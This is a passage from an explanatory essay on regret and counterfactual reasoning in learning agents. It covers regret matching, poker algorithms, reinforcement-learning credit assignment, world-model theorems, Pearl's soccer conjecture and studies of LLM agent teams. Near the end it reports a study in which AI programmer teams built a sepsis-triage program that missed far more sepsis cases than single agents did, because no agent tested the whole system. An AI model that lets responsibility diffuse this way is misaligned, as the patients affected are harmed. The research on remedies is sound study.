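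An algorithm can also compute regrets as it plays and act on them. In regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret for not having taken it, and ignores actions whose total is zero or less. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. The program plays rock, its opponent plays paper, and the program loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is 1 dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 dollars better. In round 2 the program happens to play scissors and loses to rock:

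| Move | Regret from round 1 | Chance in round 2 | Regret from round 2 | Total regret | Chance in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Paper | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Scissors | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |

This is the simplest form of counterfactual self-evaluation. The program doesn't have to infer any hidden circumstances, because it can see the opponent's move and use the rules of the game to work out what every other move would have earned.

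An opponent who knows the method can exploit it. After round 1, the opponent can work out that the program will not play rock, so scissors is safe. Neller and Lanctot warn that the program learns to regret a bias only after the opponent has exploited it. They recommend training two copies against each other. In rock-paper-scissors, and in any other two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the copies' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The chances of playing each move still fluctuate from round to round.

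The formula also holds the opponent's moves fixed. That is correct for a single round with simultaneous moves, but it can be badly wrong over many rounds. Suppose two players each cooperate or defect for 100 rounds. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5. The opponent cooperates at first and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 300 points. Constant defection against those same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the agent's external regret is 200. But if the agent had actually defected every time, the opponent would have defected from round 2 onward, and the agent would have earned only 5 + 99 = 104. "I should have defected" is therefore false, even though the regret is large and correctly calculated.

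### Poker

In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended regret matching to games with many moves and hidden cards. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, keeps separate regrets for each information set, which is everything a player can see at a given point in the game. In poker, this is the player's own cards and the betting so far, so a single information set covers every hand her opponent might hold.

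Neller and Lanctot demonstrate the algorithm on Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in 1 chip and receive one card. Suppose the program holds the queen and doesn't bet, and its opponent then bets 1 more chip. The program can fold and lose 1 chip, or call, which wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. Suppose also that the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack half the time. When the program holds the queen, the chance that the opponent has the king and bets is 0.5, and the chance that it has the jack and bets is 0.25.

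- **Calling** is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5.
- **Folding** is worth 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75.
- **Calling half the time**, which is what the program does now, is worth −0.625.

The regret for not always calling is therefore −0.5 + 0.625 = 0.125, so the program will call more often. This regret is called "counterfactual" because it is calculated as if the program had been trying to reach this point in the game, regardless of how often it actually declines to bet with a queen. Despite the name, the result is an average over the cards the opponent might hold, and doesn't measure what would have happened against the card the opponent actually had.

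A player's overall regret can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so a program can reduce the total by minimizing regret at each one separately, which made large games manageable. The program Cepheus computed a nearly perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em in 2015 (*SpinGPT*, 2025). Two years later, DeepStack and Libratus, which also relied on minimizing counterfactual regret, beat professionals at the far larger no-limit version.

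Researchers are still improving the method. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) splits it into three pieces of code, one that accumulates regrets, one that turns them into a strategy and one that averages the strategies. A language model then rewrites each piece to look for better variants.

It is no longer plausible that a program has to compute regrets to play games with hidden information well, even though programs that do so have succeeded in poker. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over 7,000 training runs on five large games, neural-network methods based on counterfactual regret failed to outperform generic policy gradients, which learn from the rewards they receive. This result doesn't apply to Cepheus, which used no neural network. *Deep (Predictive)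 Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has since reported a neural version that converges faster than other algorithms of its type, so regret-based methods may yet outperform policy gradients.

### Learning from received rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, using numerical rewards. One of the oldest methods, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each action it makes one correction:

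Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose α is 0.1, and Willy rates holding out the carrot at 0.58 and setting it on the floor at 0.55. Willy holds out the carrot, the bunny refuses, the reward is 0 and the episode ends. The rating for holding it out falls to 0.58 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.58) = 0.522, so next time Willy sets the carrot on the floor. Willy has learned from the failure without considering whether this bunny would have eaten from the floor.

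Q-learning compares actions by keeping a rating for each one. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) points out that these ratings estimate what would happen if the agent took an action, not what would have happened if it had taken a different one. The ratings are therefore a numerical version of McCarthy's "can", but they don't cover "could have".

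Policy-gradient methods can learn without rating each action separately. They adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if the reward that followed was higher than usual in that situation and less likely if it was lower. If Willy usually earns 0.5 and earns 0 for holding out the carrot, the program lowers the probability of holding it out. The probability of setting it down rises only because the two must add up to 1.

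Developers train language models to reason in much the same way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the methods. One of the simplest, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the scores. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Every token, or word fragment, in an answer then gets the same credit or blame. DeepSeek trained its model R1 this way, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right, and R1 learned to reason at length. Its answers to problems from one 2025 mathematics contest average about 23,000 tokens, and the training signal doesn't indicate which tokens mattered. The training does compare alternative answers, but the model produced all of them, so nobody has to imagine what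 another answer would have scored.

### Low regret without computing regret

EXP3, an algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues, keeps an agent's external regret low even if the agent sees only the payoff of each action it takes and an adversary fixed all the payoffs in advance. EXP3 gives each of K actions a weight. It usually picks actions in proportion to their weights, but occasionally explores by picking one uniformly at random. When it takes an action that had probability p and gets a payoff x between 0 and 1, it records x/p for that action and 0 for every other action. It then multiplies each action's weight by exp(γ × recorded value / K), where γ is a small number that also sets how often it explores.

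Suppose paper would earn 1 this round, and EXP3 plays paper with probability 0.2. It records 1/0.2 = 5 for paper when it plays paper and 0 otherwise, so its estimate is correct on average (0.2 × 5 = 1), although both 5 and 0 are wrong for this round. EXP3's estimate of any particular missed opportunity is never correct, but the errors cancel out over many rounds. With a suitable γ, its expected regret is at most about 2.63√(TK ln K). For K = 3 actions and T = 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 480, or less than 0.05 per round.

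Researchers sometimes call reweighting methods similar to EXP3's "counterfactual", but Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, deny that such methods are counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because they don't infer the hidden circumstances of an episode and then replay it with a different action. This is one reply to the objection that EXP3 does evaluate itself because its records estimate what the other actions would have earned.

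So regret has two roles. In regret matching, the agent computes regret and uses it to choose. With EXP3, regret is a measure analysts use to evaluate the agent, and calculating it requires knowing all the payoffs. The casino simulations also used regret to measure performance. Low regret therefore indicates how well an agent performs, but not whether it ever considers what it should have done.

### Pretending to have aimed at what happened

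Looking back may still be useful. An agent that learns only from rewards can't learn much when it almost never gets one. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 50 bits there are more than 10¹⁵ patterns, so an agent that starts out flipping bits at random will almost never receive anything but −1.

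Hindsight experience replay stores each attempt a second time with a different target. Suppose the program starts from 0000, aims for 1011 and ends at 0100. The attempt failed, but the same flips would have succeeded if the target had been 0100, so the program also learns from the attempt as though that had been the target. Because the program receives the target as an input, it can generalize what it learns from one target to another. A neural-network version of Q-learning solved this bit-flipping task for up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with the relabelled attempts.

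The replay requires no model of the world, because changing the goal doesn't change what the flips do. Like the passenger who imagined an oncoming car, it leaves the agent's actions as they were and changes something else, in this case the goal. The program learns that its flips would have been right for another purpose, but not what it should have done instead, such as flipping the third bit.

### Replaying the same puzzle

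Buesing and colleagues do change the actions. They use Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In their version, the grid is 10 by 10 with three boxes, and at each step every square has a 90% chance of appearing empty to the agent, whatever it contains. After 50 steps, the combined observations reveal much more about the original layout than the agent could have known at the start.

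The counterfactually-guided policy search algorithm follows Pearl's three steps. It infers the starting layout from the complete record of an attempt, substitutes different actions, and simulates the results. It runs ten alternative attempts for each inferred layout and trains the policy on them. This produced better policies than training on layouts a model had generated from scratch, which were often impossible to solve.

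The benefit came largely from practising on real puzzles. Buesing and colleagues also gave the algorithm the true rules for how boxes move, let it see the actual layouts while it learned to infer them, and used a pretrained expert to supply some of the alternative moves. They say their most restrictive assumption is probably that the agent can infer the hidden circumstances accurately. An agent that infers them wrongly may attribute to its own actions what the environment caused, and overestimate how well the actions it didn't take would have turned out.

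### Skill and luck

Mesnard and colleagues try to get some of the benefit without a model. In their example, Alice plays soccer with strangers and makes several mistakes, but her side wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected an even match, her expected result was 0. An ordinary policy gradient compares the win with that expectation and reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes. If she had known how good Megan was, she would have expected a result close to 1, and the policy gradient would have reinforced her actions very little.

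Counterfactual credit assignment makes this correction automatically. One neural network takes the whole episode as input, including what happened after the action, and summarizes whatever helps to predict the reward. The summary must contain no information about the action itself, so a second network is trained to predict the action from the summary, and training removes whatever makes that prediction succeed. The algorithm then scores the action by the difference between the actual reward and the reward predicted from the summary. If information about the action leaks into the summary, the algorithm attributes every result to luck and stops learning, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

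Counterfactual credit assignment was tested in a game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, for no reward, and ten apples in the second. In the third, it can open a door for a reward of 1 if it has the key. The apples are worth either 1 or 10 each, depending on the episode, so the total for an agent that collects all ten varies by 90 points for reasons unrelated to the key. An ordinary policy-gradient method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while counterfactual credit assignment learned to do so quickly and consistently. When apples were always worth 1, the ordinary method solved the game perfectly too.

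That pattern fits a proof by Mesnard and colleagues. If the summary is independent of the action, their correction leaves the average adjustment to the policy unchanged and can only reduce the noise in the estimate of how good the action was. So an agent that looks back learns the same policy from less experience. In practice, this difference can determine whether the agent learns at all, as it did with 50 bits.

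In all three methods, too, it is the training program that reviews past actions. Once training is over, an engineer can delete the network that reads whole episodes, and the policy will act exactly as before. The finished agent may therefore be unable to compare what it did with what it could have done, even if it learned from millions of such comparisons.

### Credit in 2026

Credit assignment matters more now that language models take on longer tasks. Zhang cites one setup in which programming agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent fails because of one bad command on its third turn, a method like GRPO penalizes dozens of sensible later steps as heavily as the bad command.

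In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) compare the actual result with simulations that replace some of the agent's actions with others. They divide the difference using Shapley values, which average each action's contribution over every possible order of replacement. Suppose a reward of 1 depends on both picking up a key and opening a door, and replacing either action would lose it. The action replaced first accounts for the whole loss, and each action comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a credit of 1/2. In small test environments, their method learned from less experience than earlier methods, including counterfactual credit assignment, and some of the earlier methods never found a good policy. Li and colleagues also prove that redistributing the reward this way doesn't change which policy is best.

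A related approach measures how much more likely an action looks once we know that the attempt succeeded. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applied this to language-model agents by running the model again with the outcome in view. *GraphHCA* (2026) then showed that the extra run is unnecessary. By Bayes' rule, the quantity equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance of success before it, so it can be calculated from two ordinary forecasts instead of a judgment made in hindsight. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time from one web page and 60% from the page it clicks through to, the ratio is 1.5 and the click deserves credit.

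Records of what happened may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. In an example adapted from Zhang, a hidden coin flip decides which of two tools an agent uses, and the agent always succeeds. Either tool 1 always works and tool 0 works only when the coin selects it, or the reverse is true. The logs are identical in both cases, but always using tool 1 instead of tool 0 would raise the success rate from 50% to 100% in the first case and lower it from 100% to 50% in the second. A randomized trial of the tools would show which case is true, unlike with the two button models.

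### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

Algorithms that learn only from received rewards might still acquire knowledge that supports counterfactuals. Two theorems seem to suggest this, and both use regret only to measure performance.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose decision affects its payoff but not its environment, like a forecaster who can't change the weather. They assume that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. Someone may force, shift or scramble any of the environment's variables, either with certainty or with some probability, and the agent knows which intervention has taken place. If the agent's regret is low under every such intervention, then for almost all environments, an observer who knows the payoffs can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model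 of everything that influences those payoffs. The model is exact if the agent has zero regret.

We can illustrate the reconstruction with a forecaster that earns a point for correctly predicting rain or no rain. We tell it that with probability q someone will disperse the clouds, and otherwise nothing will change. If the ordinary chance of rain is p, it is now (1 − q)p. As we raise q, a perfect forecaster predicts rain until that chance falls below one half. If it switches to predicting no rain at q = 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 80%. We then force the humidity up and repeat the test. If the switch now comes at q = 0.444, the chance of rain with high humidity is 0.5/0.556, or about 90%. We have inferred the effect of humidity on rain from the forecaster's predictions alone.

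The theorem's premise is demanding, since an agent that decides well under every announced intervention is already answering many questions about what would happen if someone changed something. It is therefore not very surprising that the agent has causal knowledge. It is more surprising that a single kind of decision reveals all of it. Of Pearl's three kinds of question, the theorem yields answers to those about interventions, but not to counterfactual questions about particular past events, which even complete knowledge of interventions almost never settles. It also doesn't require a model of the agent, because the reconstructed model covers only the environment.

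Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the changes to the environment and vary the goals. Their agent acts in a finite world that it can fully observe, where every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. Someone gives it goals made up of as many as n steps, sometimes with a choice between two routes. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then work out from its policy the probability P that any given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

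√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the error is at most about 10 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and about 1 point if it can handle 5,000. The proof uses either-or goals. In a simplified version, a robot has a lever that sometimes opens a hatch, and before pulling it 100 times, the robot must choose between "the hatch opens at most r times" and "the hatch opens more than r times". If the robot changes its choice when r reaches about 70, we can infer that the lever works about 70% of the time.

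An agent whose goals concern only the next state is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy can be perfect and still contain no information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment, and its proof assumes less about the agents.

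The model that an observer recovers predicts what each action would lead to from each state. That is enough for planning, but Richens and colleagues note that the model needn't specify how variables that change at the same time affect one another. It also doesn't describe how the agent chooses, so the agent needs no model of itself. The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, but, like the tic-tac-toe table, it wouldn't compare anything.

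The two button models show that this has little to do with hindsight. Each button succeeds half the time in both models, so a robot could be as capable as the theorem requires in either world, and an observer would extract the same 50% from its policy. The observer could not tell from that policy whether, after a failure, the robot should have pressed the other button.

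## Do agents coordinate better when they can say "you should have"?

A robot with two buttons may never discover by itself that it should have pressed the other one, but a teammate who could see the hidden coin might know and tell it. Pearl suspects that the sensation of free will exists partly to make such exchanges possible. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, the last chapter of *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he conjectures that a team of robots, however skilled individually, would play better soccer if they communicated as if they had free will, as agents who believed they had options. He told Quanta Magazine that the first sign of free will in robots would be remarks like "You should have done better", and that better soccer would come next.

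### The coach and the player's software

Pearl's argument starts with a coach who takes a human player out of the game and tells him he should have passed the ball to Charlie. The coach wants him to choose differently in similar situations, but there are too many to list, and the coach hardly knows what makes them similar. He also can't repair the player's decision-making directly, because he doesn't know what Pearl calls the player's software. But the bad pass is a sample of what that software does, so the coach can point to whatever produced it by naming a better pass. The player must then find the processes responsible and reset their priorities so that Charlie comes first next time. In a clip from AI Podcast's *Judea Pearl*, Pearl says the alternative would be to tell the player to go and change his software.

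His other example is a house robot that vacuums while its owner is asleep. The owner complains, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The robot should conclude that it mustn't vacuum upstairs or downstairs while he sleeps, but may when he is awake or out, or if the vacuum cleaner has a silencer. It can work this out from one remark if it knows that vacuum cleaners make noise, that noise wakes people, and that waking makes some people unhappy.

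However, a coach can also correct a learner that has no concept of its own options. In DAgger, an algorithm Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, the learner acts, an expert marks what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on all the corrections so far. The expert needs no access to the learner's software. A neural network learner doesn't need a model of its own software either, because the training procedure calculates how much each connection contributed to the choice and adjusts that connection.

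DAgger usually needs many corrections, while the house robot is supposed to learn from one. The house robot's additional resource is mostly knowledge of the world. A model of itself would help when the same mistake can have several sources. Suppose a robot passed to Joe when it should have passed to Charlie. Its camera may have missed Charlie, or the robot may have seen him but underestimated the chance that the ball would reach him. Or it may have estimated everything correctly but given more weight to keeping the ball than to scoring. Each fault needs a different repair, and an observer on the sideline can't tell which one occurred. The robot can identify the fault if it stored what it saw, expected and intended, and knows roughly what each part of its program does.

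Pearl thinks the software for agency would need at least three parts: a causal model of the world, a causal model of the agent's own software, and a memory of how its intentions corresponded to outside events. The model of the software can be superficial, and has to be, because he says no machine can process a complete copy of its own software. An early form of the idea appears in his Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012). Alan Turing had suggested that a programmer could trace a learning machine's weaknesses to their causes and correct them, and Pearl asks why a machine with a blueprint of itself shouldn't do that on its own.

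The coach argument may require players to know more about their own decisions than they do. Pearl himself observes that the reasons a player gives for passing to Joe rarely triggered the pass, and that the player may have constructed them afterward. If so, the player has no reliable record of what went wrong, and perhaps he improves just by practicing the other pass. A robot could keep an accurate record, but an engineer could also read that record and copy the repaired program into every robot on the team, which a coach can't do with players. The argument therefore seems strongest for agents that can't inspect or rewrite one another, such as robots from different makers, or a robot and a person. Pearl says it remains to be seen whether the illusion of free will helps robots communicate with each other, but that they will certainly need the vocabulary of options and intents to talk naturally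 with humans.

### What Pearl has said since

In later interviews, Pearl keeps the conjecture but is less sure where it leads. On the podcast, he imagines robots that bench a teammate for not passing at the right time, but he leaves open whether they would play better and says that no test of free will exists yet. *The Book of Why* predicted that machines able to reflect on their own actions would tell good from evil at least as reliably as humans. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked whether regret could still equip a machine to make ethical judgments, Pearl replied that regret and responsibility would be part of general AI, but that he didn't know where this would go and that a machine with both might still decide to dominate the world.

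He also changed his mind about what machines can learn from passive data. The text that language models train on contains other people's causal knowledge, so the models can repeat correct answers to causal questions without doing experiments. A model trained on thousands of match reports can already produce the sentence "you should have passed to Charlie", so hearing robots talk this way is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2018.

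Pearl has been less consistent about whether such robots would really have free will. In 2018 he said "absolutely". In another AI Podcast clip, he says "faking it is having it". In Causal Bandits Podcast's *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence* (2024), he says machines will act as though they have free will but won't have it. The soccer conjecture is about how the robots communicate, so it can be true on any of these views.

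No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether agents coordinate better when they can say "you should have". A fair test would compare a team that exchanges "should have" remarks with an identical team that exchanges facts, such as "Charlie was unmarked", or instructions, such as "look left before you pass", in messages of the same length. Comparing the first team with robots that say nothing would not be enough, because any useful message might improve coordination. There is good evidence, however, about what agents can achieve without such remarks.

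### Coordination without a word

Whereas external regret compares an agent's record with its best single action, internal regret looks for a more specific mistake, of the form "whenever I played a, I should have played c":

R(a → c) = Σ [u(c, bₜ) − u(a, bₜ)], summed over the rounds t in which the agent played a.

Suppose a player plays 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. She loses 10 times with rock against paper, wins 10 times with paper against rock, and wins 10 times with scissors against paper, so she finishes 10 dollars ahead. Her external regret is zero because no fixed move would have done better. Scissors every time would have won 20 rounds and lost 10, and paper every time would have won 10 and drawn 20. But whenever she played rock, she should have played scissors, which would have turned 10 losses into 10 wins. Her internal regret for that swap is 20 dollars.

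Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that players can coordinate by each attending to their own internal regret. Under their rule, a player whose last move was a considers how much more they would have earned by playing c every time they played a. The player switches to c with a probability proportional to that regret, averaged over all the rounds so far, and otherwise repeats a. If everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of the combinations of moves converge to the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, it is as if a mediator, such as a traffic light, drew a combination of moves at random and privately told each player their part, and nobody could gain by disobeying.

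The game of chicken shows how this works. Two delivery robots repeatedly approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each must either yield or go. The first number in each cell is robot 1's payoff and the second is robot 2's:

| | Robot 2 yields | Robot 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Robot 1 goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both robots have yielded every time so far, each would have earned 7 instead of 6 per round by going, so each has an average regret of 1. The rule divides this regret by a constant, which must be fairly large, to get the probability of switching. If the constant is 20, each robot has a 5% chance of going next time, so mutual yielding doesn't last.

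Now suppose that after 300 meetings, the robots have both yielded 100 times, robot 1 alone has gone 100 times and robot 2 alone has gone 100 times. If robot 1 had gone whenever it yielded, it would have gained 1 point in each of the 100 meetings where robot 2 also yielded, but lost 2 in each of the 100 where robot 2 went. If it had yielded whenever it went, it would have lost 1 point each time. So robot 1 has no internal regret, and by symmetry neither does robot 2. They average (6 + 7 + 2) / 3 = 5 points and never collide. If each robot chose independently, the only equilibrium that treated them alike would have each one go a third of the time. They would then collide in one meeting out of nine and average about 4.67 points.

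The robots exchange no messages, and neither needs to know the other's payoffs. Their shared history coordinates them in place of the traffic light. Each robot does judge its own past moves against the alternatives, but it never voices that judgment. Even this is more than the result requires, since Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2001 that players can come close to the set of correlated equilibria when they see only the payoffs they receive and so can't calculate what another move would have earned in a given round.

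The theorem doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. The set also includes the one with occasional collisions, and another in which robot 1 always yields and earns 2 while robot 2 earns 7. Teammates with the same goal can get stuck too. Suppose two soccer robots score 10% of the time when they attack together on the left, 20% of the time when they attack together on the right, and never when they split up. After a hundred attacks on the left, neither robot has any regret, because going right alone would never have scored. "We should have gone right" is true, but internal regret doesn't measure this because it holds the teammate's move fixed. A coach's remark could help, but so could "let's go right next time", which involves no judgment about the past.

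### Sharing out the credit

Teammates also have to learn from a result that they produced together. If five robots all receive the same reward when one of them scores, a robot that did nothing useful learns to do it again. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy called the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

Here G is the team's score and a is the list of everyone's actions. Suppose three robots search a building and the team scores a point for each room that at least one of them searches. Robots 1 and 2 both search the kitchen and robot 3 searches the cellar, so the team scores 2. If the default is to do nothing, the difference reward for robot 1 is 2 − 2 = 0, because robot 2 would still have searched the kitchen. Robot 2 also receives 0, and robot 3 receives 1. If robot 2 had searched the attic instead, the team would have scored 3 and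 every robot would have received 1.

The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i's actual action, so when agent i changes its action while the others keep theirs, its own reward changes by exactly as much as the team's. An agent therefore can't raise its difference reward by lowering the team's reward. It also no longer gets credit for what its teammates would have achieved without it.

Calculating difference rewards normally takes an extra simulation for each agent, and someone has to choose the default. Foerster and colleagues removed both needs in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018). They train a network called a critic to estimate Q(s, u), the reward the team can expect when it is in state s and its members take the joint action u. They then score agent i's action by

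Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ)),

where the sum covers every action u′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, πᵢ(u′ᵢ) is the probability that its policy gave to that action, and u₋ᵢ is what its teammates did. The default is thus the agent's own average behavior. Suppose a robot passes to Joe and the critic estimates the chance of a goal under each alternative:

| Action | Probability under the policy | Chance of a goal | Score |
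|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to Joe | 50% | 20% | −7 points |
| Pass to Charlie | 30% | 50% | +23 points |
| Shoot | 20% | 10% | −17 points |

The average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 27%, and passing to Joe is 7 percentage points worse, so the training procedure makes that pass less likely. The table contains the same information that Pearl's coach gives the player, but the robots never receive it. As in counterfactual credit assignment, only the training procedure makes the comparison, here using a critic that takes the whole field as input.

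In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, teams trained with Foerster and colleagues' method did better on average than teams trained with similar methods that lacked this comparison. But *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) reported that three other methods significantly outperformed theirs on a larger set of battles. In one of the three, each agent ran Q-learning by itself, with no attempt to separate its contribution from its teammates'. Samvelyan and colleagues attributed the gap to those methods' reuse of old experience. The result therefore shows that other features of a learning method can matter more than the comparison, but not that the comparison is useless.

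### Can a language model find the mistake?

Teams of language-model agents can talk to each other in ordinary sentences, so they could exchange remarks like the coach's. To benefit from these remarks, they would first have to identify which agent should have done what. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model can do this from the record of a failed task. They collected 184 failures from 127 agent teams that had tried to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent a total of more than 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their verdicts.

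A decisive error is defined counterfactually, as a mistake that, if corrected with all earlier steps left alone, would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition also assumes that later steps would adjust to be correct, which tends to put the blame on early mistakes. If a defender loses the ball and the goalkeeper then fumbles an easy save, the defender is responsible by this definition, although a coach might well criticize the goalkeeper more.

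The judge was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. When it read the whole record at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was much worse at finding the right step. The best method for that, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, was right 14.2% of the time, barely above the roughly 12% for guessing. In the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero. The reasoning model o1 found the right step somewhat more often than GPT-4o but named the right agent less often when it read the whole record at once.

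The model was better at assigning blame across many failures than for a single one. On one team of agents with fixed membership, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An engineer can use that answer to decide which agent to improve, even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong. But a teammate who said "you should have" after each failure would be relying on the individual verdicts.

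*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) applied Pearl's three steps to the same records. Its prompt asks the model to infer why an agent acted as it did, propose the smallest correction, and predict whether the team would then have succeeded. Accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose to about 47% for automatically designed teams and 29% for the hand-built one. Changing only the question produced this large improvement, which suggests that the earlier judges were looking for something that seemed wrong without checking whether it had affected the outcome. But the model still only predicts how the corrected run would go, and an engineer who had saved the team's state could actually run it.

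These experiments test whether an outside model can find the mistaken step by reading the record afterward. Nobody gave the model's verdicts back to the agents to see whether they did better next time. The models are also old by now, and stronger ones may find the step more reliably.

### Criticism or a named job?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, let agents criticize one another and measured how the team performed. They used five models from the AI company Anthropic and compared a single agent with a team whose members all ran on the same model. In the main task, a project manager and eight programmers built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient.

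No program could meet both the sepsis goal and the budget. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the budget allows the program to treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 of them had sepsis. The team therefore had to decide which goal to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

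Several plausible remedies failed to close the gap reliably:

- **Review:** a programmer could finish a module only after a reviewer approved it. Dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers and the manager each took this role in different versions.
- **Safety review:** the same arrangements, with instructions to consider how the work affected the safety of the whole system.
- **Group chat:** all nine agents could raise problems with one another. This helped somewhat with two of the more capable models.
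- **Shared responsibility:** every programmer was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

Results were better when one programmer was made the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. This was effective with three models but uneven with the other two. The most reliable remedy was to appoint a safety lead and also have the manager write a document, before dividing up the work, setting out what safety required of the whole system.

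To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's, but only 4 points more among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing. These three behaviors accounted for about three quarters of the benefit of having a safety lead, but almost none of the benefit of the document. The document seems to have worked by making the programmers more cautious.

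This is limited evidence for diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its findings. In a second task, where a news recommender had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, combining the lead and the document was again the most reliable remedy, but the three behaviors clearly explained the gap for only one model.

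The experiment isn't a test of Pearl's conjecture either. Reviewers commented before accepting the work, so the programmer could still change it, whereas the coach speaks after the play is over and hopes for a better pass next time. None of the agent teams had a second task on which to do better. A request for changes does tell an agent what it should have done, but a programmer whose module passes every check can comply with all such requests while nobody runs the whole program. The coach's remark works because passing was clearly the player's job, whereas no agent was responsible for testing the finished system until someone assigned that job.

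## What does regret do for people and animals?

Pearl also has an argument for his soccer conjecture that doesn't depend on robot experiments. He told Quanta Magazine that evolution gave people the sensation of free will, so it evidently serves some computational function. This is plausible, but not everything evolution produces has a use. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries its oxygen, for example, but the color itself does nothing for us. The sensation of free will might likewise be a by-product of something useful, such as planning, or people might acquire it from their culture.

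Research on regret bears on Pearl's premise, because regret usually comes with the thought that one could have done otherwise. But regret also involves a comparison and an emotion. Suppose a woman drives home by the back roads and then hears that the highway was clear. She may compare the two trips, feel bad about the difference, and believe she was free to take the highway. A navigation program can make the same comparison without feeling anything. So evidence that the comparison is useful doesn't show that the emotion or the belief in one's freedom is useful too.

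### Patients who felt no regret

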